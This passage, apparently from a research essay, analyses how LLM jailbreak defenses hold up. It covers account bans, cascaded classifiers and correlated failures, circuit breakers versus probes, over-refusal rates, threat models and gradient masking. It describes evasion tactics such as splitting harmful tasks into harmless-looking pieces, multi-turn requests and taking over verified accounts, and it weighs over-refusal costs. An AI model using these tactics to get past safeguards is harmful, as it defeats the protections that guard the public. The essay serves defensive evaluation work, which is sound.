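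Rate limits and account bans restrict attackers who rely on repeated attempts. Suppose each altered version of a request has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. With 10,000 tries, the attacker almost certainly succeeds. If the provider closes the account after 20 flagged tries, the chance of success per account is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, and the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. The attack now requires many accounts that the provider can't link to one another, even though the defense is no better at judging a single request.

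False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a business that sends a million harmless requests would collect about 500 flags. The provider therefore has to consider how often an account triggers flags and what the flagged requests contain. Even then, some attackers will hide among a busy customer's traffic. None of the companies' documents measures how much bans or rate limits reduce successful attacks, so the size of this advantage in practice is unknown.

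A provider can also respond after an attack succeeds. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic lists a bug bounty program, threat intelligence and rapid responses to jailbreaks among its protections for Opus 5. Its red-teaming can therefore improve the defenses as well as test them, since a reported attack can become training data for the next classifier. The developer of an open model can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

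Probes are easy to update because a developer can retrain one without changing the model. To extend RR to a new kind of harm, the developer would have to change the model's weights and then check again that the model still writes, reasons and follows instructions properly. This may be one reason the published production systems read activations instead of rerouting them, though neither company says so.

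Updates can't remove answers that attackers already have, and they depend on someone noticing the attack. Published studies usually test attacks on a defense that doesn't change, so they can show that a first attack is possible but provide little evidence of how long it would keep working.

Anthropic exempts verified security professionals from certain blocks on Opus 5, which lets the company be stricter with everyone else. Attackers can try to obtain the exemption by deceiving the people who check applications or by taking over a verified account.

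### How layers combine

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives their combined miss rate only if either layer can stop an attack by itself and a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

A cascade fails the first condition. In Anthropic's system, the second classifier never sees an attack that the probe doesn't escalate. Suppose the probe fails to escalate 2% of attacks, and the second stage wrongly clears 5% of those that reach it. The system then misses

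2% + (98% × 5%) = 6.9%

and not 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. A cascade reduces cost and false alarms, because the second stage examines only what the probe escalates and can clear most of it. It doesn't reduce misses in the same way. Developers compensate by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it escalates nearly every attack along with a lot of harmless traffic.

The model's refusal training and the classifiers around it come closer to meeting the first condition, since either can stop a harmful answer. They may still not meet the second. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system with two such layers. Ordinary jailbreaks make up 900 of them, and each layer misses 2% of these. The other 100 split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and each layer misses 80% of these.

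| | Ordinary jailbreaks | Divided tasks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each layer | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Missed by both layers | 0.4 | 64 | 64 |
| Missed by three such layers | 0.01 | 51 | 51 |

Each layer misses 9.8% of all attacks, and 64 attacks get past both, compared with about 10 if the layers failed independently. Adding a third layer of the same quality lowers the total only to 51, when independent failures would leave about one. The layers stop almost all ordinary jailbreaks, and nearly all the attacks that still get through are of a kind that every layer handles badly.

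An attacker who discovers this will stop sending ordinary jailbreaks and only divide tasks. The two layers will then miss 64% of attempts, although each looked about 90% effective in testing. Even the 64% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the layers' misses are unrelated within each kind of attack. If both layers missed the same divided tasks, the miss rate would be 80%.

The sessions in which Trajectory Labs combined Fable 5.1 with a weaker model resemble the second kind of attack. Each request was acceptable under Anthropic's policy, so even a perfect classifier would have allowed them all if it judged each one separately. A control that examined an account's requests together might have helped, if they all came from one account.

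A developer therefore gains most from layers that fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by comparing how their classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges. The rankings of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. This explains why adding a probe, which takes almost no extra compute, helped more than adding a second text classifier. However, they measured the correlation on existing attacks. An attacker trying to beat both layers will look for cases where both fail, and those may be easier to find than the correlation suggests.

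RR could be another layer of this kind, since it might disrupt an answer written in a code that a text classifier doesn't recognize. But people who broke RR avoided particular terms and spread a request over several turns, and both tactics could also help against a probe. Whether RR would add much to a system like Anthropic's depends on how much the attacks that defeat RR overlap with those that defeat probes.

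### Refusing harmless requests

Most users of a deployed system mean no harm, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects many of them. Zou and colleagues found that representation rerouting (RR) raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on WildChat from 2.2% to 6.2%. Confirm Labs, which attacked circuit breakers soon after their release, found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on a different test, OR-Bench.

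WildChat contains real requests to a chatbot, most of them far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, so it is closer to the average customer's experience. OR-Bench consists of safe requests that language models wrote to sound dangerous, which is closer to the experience of a customer whose work involves poisons, weapons or malware. RR's training included some requests of this kind, but evidently not enough to teach the model to distinguish them from harmful ones.

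An overall average can almost completely hide the second group. If 1% of a provider's traffic resembled OR-Bench, the rise from 4% to 38.5% would add only about a third of a percentage point to its total refusal rate, but the customers who sent that 1% would have more than one in three of those requests refused.

Probes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding requests but 6.71% of short, harmless questions about security. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. A cascade can correct such mistakes by passing flagged requests to a second classifier. RR allows no such check, because the model's answer has already broken down by the time it could be reviewed.

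Anthropic set the threshold of each of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. RR raised the refusal rate on the same dataset by four percentage points, 40 times as much. The comparison is partly unfair to RR, because Anthropic's classifiers covered only weapons of mass destruction, while RR was meant to prevent harmful answers of every kind. Some of the extra refusals may also have been correct, because real users sometimes ask for harmful things. Even so, a provider would find it hard to justify refusing another 4% of ordinary conversations.

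RR adds no computation after training, but a probe adds almost none and Anthropic's whole cascade adds about 1%, so a provider has little reason to prefer RR on those grounds. A provider could apply RR more weakly, or only to a narrow set of harms, which should reduce mistaken refusals. However, Zou and colleagues' results for separate categories suggest that narrower training would also protect less well against harms outside the chosen set.

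Developers of the strongest models face the same trade-off with probes. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater cyber abilities, and accepts that the safeguards will block some legitimate work. These safeguards interrupt harmless defensive programming less often than its predecessor Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's do.

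## Which attacker a defense should be tested against

Researchers who tested defenses in 2026 still disagreed about what an attacker can do. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a jailbreak filter, assumes the attacker can only send text and read the result. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also assumes an attacker without the target's weights, but includes prompts found with another model's gradients. *Revisiting JBShield* gives the attacker the weights and all the detector's settings, and treats this as the worst case for a deployed defense. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, covers attackers with and without the weights but excludes prefilling, on the grounds that it manipulates the model from outside. However, some APIs have offered prefilling to ordinary customers.

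Attacks on the same circuit-breaker model have succeeded on 2.5% to 100% of requests, depending largely on what researchers let the attacker do.

### Everything except the key

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where it goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They likewise assume that the attacker knows how a defense works and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the defense rather than the attacker's limitations. They have good evidence that weaker tests mislead. They broke 12 defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In their view, an experiment that fails to break a defense does not prove that the defense is robust.

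This view allows tests that aren't white-box. Kerckhoffs let the defender keep a key secret, and for a model behind an API the weights are the closest thing to a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, proposes that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query it, but that the defender may keep the weights secret. A worst-case API customer could therefore read the circuit-breaker paper, train copies of the defense and spend months searching for attacks, but could not write vectors into the provider's model.

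Secret weights are only partly like a secret key, because a bank can replace a leaked key in minutes but a developer can't take back leaked weights. And if a provider built its model by adding representation rerouting (RR) to an open model, an attacker who finds out which open model it used already has most of the information the provider is keeping secret.

### What an attack costs

Under the worst-case standard, a defense that attackers eventually beat has failed, however long it took them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so the purpose of a defense is to increase the resources attacks require. If RR forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often for each success, someone who holds this view could call that a strong result, even though the attacker still succeeds.

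Athalye and colleagues say that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for seconds, but much less convincing for weeks of skilled work. Nasr and colleagues accept defenses that would take more computation to break than anyone has. Most real safeguards fall between these extremes, and for them, knowing how much a defense multiplies the cost of an attack is of little use without knowing the starting cost. Raising the price of an answer from $20 to $80 might stop someone who is just curious, but not someone who would pay $1,000.

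It is also hard to say how much work and money an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work.

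Even a careful measurement covers only the attacks that somebody tried. An easier attack may exist, and once someone publishes it, others can use it without having to discover it themselves. Measuring how much effort it takes to break a defense therefore requires the same informed, determined attacker that Nasr and colleagues call for. The two sides disagree about whether to report if the attack succeeded or how much effort it took, but researchers could easily report both.

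When a model is behind an API, the provider can limit how many requests each account sends, but not how much computing power an attacker rents. A tester can therefore reasonably cap queries at the provider's limit, allowing for attackers with several accounts, while leaving the attacker's computing power unlimited.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked whether real attackers use gradients. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They then studied about 9,000 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that people have used for decades.

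In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris rate white-box attacks that fool a deployed model as impractical for the average company, because anyone who knows that much about the company's systems usually has an easier way to do damage. They rate black-box attacks of the same type as realistic. They think a company needs a model that resists white-box attacks mainly after a breach or when it ships the model to its users.

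Raff and colleagues also weigh the attacks a defense stops against the errors it adds. In their simplest case, every error costs the same, every attack beats the ordinary model and none beats the robust one. The robust model is then worth having only if

accuracy lost < share of requests that are attacks × original accuracy.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of requests are attacks, the defense may cost at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

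A similar calculation applies to RR, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by about four percentage points. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack that would otherwise succeed, and RR stops half of these. Out of a million requests, RR prevents 50 harmful answers and refuses about 40,000 more conversations, or about 800 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That might not be worthwhile to prevent an insult, but it clearly would be to prevent useful help with a nerve agent. The right attacker to test against therefore depends partly on the harm, because a provider can reasonably ignore unlikely attackers only when they couldn't do much damage.

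Evaluations should not rely too heavily on the record of past attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues admit, "We cannot prove it (yet)," when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a provider cannot be sure whether a strange prompt came from a gradient search on an open model. Attackers may also have used simple tricks because those worked, in which case a defense that stops them would give attackers a reason to try something harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search as GCG by making random changes and keeping the best. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that research is often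 too generous to the attacker, but also that all the kinds of attacker they examined are relevant in practice.

A realistic attacker can also be a strong one. In Li and colleagues' study, people with only a chat interface broke RR far more often than its developers' gradient attacks had.

Some researchers want simpler tests instead of more realistic ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) criticizes academics for competing to break proprietary models with complex tests that others can't repeat. It recommends also working on narrower problems where success is easy to measure, with shared benchmarks and leaderboards. OpenAI's test with arithmetic problems is a good example, because the attacker had to force a particular wrong answer and no judge was needed to decide whether the attack worked. But a method that does well on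 a narrow problem may not do well on the one a provider cares about, just as training that protected Mistral-7B against GCG barely helped against PAIR. Simple tests are good for comparing methods, but a provider can't use them to estimate how often its customers would succeed at attacking its model.

### Looking for faults

A developer has the model's weights, so it can also use white-box attacks to look for weaknesses that outsiders would take longer to find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box testing finds more problems, even in a system to which customers will only have black-box access.

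White-box access lets a tester compute a gradient that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate. Attacks on activations may also expose failures that are hard to find through text, because one direction inside a model can represent an idea that people could phrase in thousands of ways. A tester with white-box access can also examine the model and its filters separately, which Anthropic's contractors could not do.

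Another reason to test with gradients is that they can make up for some of the developer's disadvantage in time and people. A developer may have a few weeks and a small team of testers before a release, but afterward thousands of people can attack the model for as long as it stays in service.

Casper and colleagues concede that black-box methods compete well with white-box ones on language models. They cite studies to show that resistance to attacks on activations indicates resistance to attacks on inputs, but those studies used image models. They still think white-box attacks are worth running on language models, because these attacks find different failures, such as those triggered by strings of gibberish that no person would think to try.

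Mathbabe, a professional auditor of algorithms, raises a blunter objection in the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix it should find out where or why. Mathbabe also prefers records of how a system treated real people to invented inputs. This makes sense for an algorithm that may treat some patients worse than others, since the records show the harm. It works less well against attackers, who look for rare inputs that may not have been recorded yet. But mathbabe is right that a flaw inside a system isn't the same as harm to anyone, and to find out whether customers can break its model, a provider has to attack it the way a customer would.

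A white-box search may find many weaknesses that no customer could reach, and fixing them can make the model worse for everyone else. For example, training against disturbed vectors made Phi-3-Mini refuse more harmless requests. It would be sensible to check whether text can trigger a weakness before fixing it, at least if the weights are secure. However, failing to find such a text is only weak evidence that none exists.

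### When a defense hides its own weakness

A white-box test is useful only if its search can find the inputs that beat a defense. Some defenses cause gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without useful gradients to guide the search, although those inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defenses from a 2018 conference. The defenses' designers had claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks designed to get around it broke six of those completely and the other partially.

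One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If the brightness rises to 0.67, the code stays the same. It jumps only when the brightness passes 0.7. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixel.

The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training. Under their own attack, which they had adapted to the encoding, the model still classified 80% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense but computed gradients as if the encoding's steps were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model with adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool, even though it had looked much harder to fool in the designers' test.

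The original results had already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. Altered images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did. A white-box attack should always do at least as well, because the attacker could have used the same images. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as an attack that fails on some inputs even with no limit on how much it can change them, and random guessing that finds inputs the gradient search missed.

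Two of these signs appear in the original tests of circuit breakers. The unlimited embedding-space attack fell far short of a 100% success rate. PAIR, which uses no gradients, also did better than GCG on Llama-3-8B with RR, although GCG had easily beaten PAIR on the undefended model.

Neither sign proves that RR masks gradients. The embedding-space attack also fell short on the undefended models, and both it and GCG did much better against RR after other researchers improved them. Doing worse than a text-only attack is also a weaker warning sign than it would be for images, because gradient attacks on text are less reliable. Whatever the cause, the low success rates were partly due to poor searches.

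Masking would be particularly unhelpful behind an API. People who write prompts by hand don't need gradients, and an attacker who wants them can compute them on a similar model without the defense, just as the altered images were made using another classifier. The developer's own tests would be affected most, because they would miss weaknesses that customers could still find.

### When a white-box result is a ceiling

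An attacker with the weights can do anything a customer can do, including typing ordinary text. If both get the same number of tries and turns, and the same rule decides what counts as a success, then

best text-only success rate ≤ best white-box success rate.

This is the main argument for treating a white-box result as an upper limit on the risk from customers. But researchers don't measure the best possible attack. They measure the one they ran:

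measured white-box success rate ≤ best white-box success rate.

The two inequalities together don't determine whether the measured white-box rate is above or below the best text-only rate. A measured rate of 10% is an upper limit on what customers can achieve only if the search was nearly as good as possible. RR's developers measured a rate of 9.6% for their embedding-space attack, but people with a chat window later reached 51.7%. Even a better search might not have given a reliable upper limit, because the attack did not include long conversations.

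A result of 100% is a valid but useless ceiling, since no success rate can be higher. White-box tests are reassuring only when a very strong search has a low success rate, and no representation-level defense has kept the rate low against unrestricted vectors. The detector proposed in *Revisiting JBShield* comes closer, with a 7% success rate for attackers limited to text, if its designers' own search was strong enough. A mathematical proof of robustness would not depend on the strength of the search. Two of the image defenses at the 2018 conference came with such proofs, but none of these defenses for language models does.

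### What would count as a misjudgment

A white-box attack is a fair test of a defense if its developers claimed to withstand such attacks, even if customers couldn't carry one out. Athalye and colleagues therefore test each defense under the conditions its developers chose, and ask anyone who uses different conditions to say so. It is a mistake, though, to use the result to judge how useful the defense is behind an API.

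A defense's value to a provider depends on how much less often it lets strong attackers with a customer's access get harmful answers, or how much more effort it makes them spend. The provider then has to weigh that benefit against the harmless requests the defense spoils.

A test understates how well a defense would work in production if the attack used access that customers don't have, and strong text-only attackers do clearly worse against the defended model than against the same model without the defense. The first condition isn't enough on its own, because a defense that fails against vector attacks may fail just as badly against text attacks.

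A test makes a defense look better than it is if attackers with only a customer's access do much better than the test suggested, using no more effort than a real attacker might. The same is true if the defense's benefit disappears once the provider's other safeguards are running, or if the testers ignored a large rise in refusals of harmless requests.

The comparison has to use the same model with and without the defense. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey with the same short title, ran 16 black-box attacks on closed and open models. The attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases on the closed models and 36.8% on the open ones, but most of that gap seems to come from requests that the open models would answer without any attack. The share of cases in which an attack produced a harmful answer that the plain request had not was almost the same, at 20.4% for closed models and 21.2% for open ones. The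 closed models also differed in size, safety training and the rules under which companies served them, so the gap is weak evidence that keeping weights secret protects a model.

The table applies these criteria to three imaginary defenses. The numbers are attack success rates in percent, and the text-only attackers are strong and know about the defense.

| Defense | Published white-box test, with defense | Text-only, without defense | Text-only, with defense | How the published test made it look |
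|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 30 | Worse than it is |
| B | 100 | 90 | 88 | About right |
| C | 5 | 90 | 60 | Better than it is |

A and B have identical published test results, so only the text-only columns can show that A is worth having and B is not. C stops a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is useful but far less than the 5% suggests. If another team later breaks C on every request by optimizing input vectors, readers who had overrated it may wrongly conclude that it does nothing, although the defense itself has not changed.
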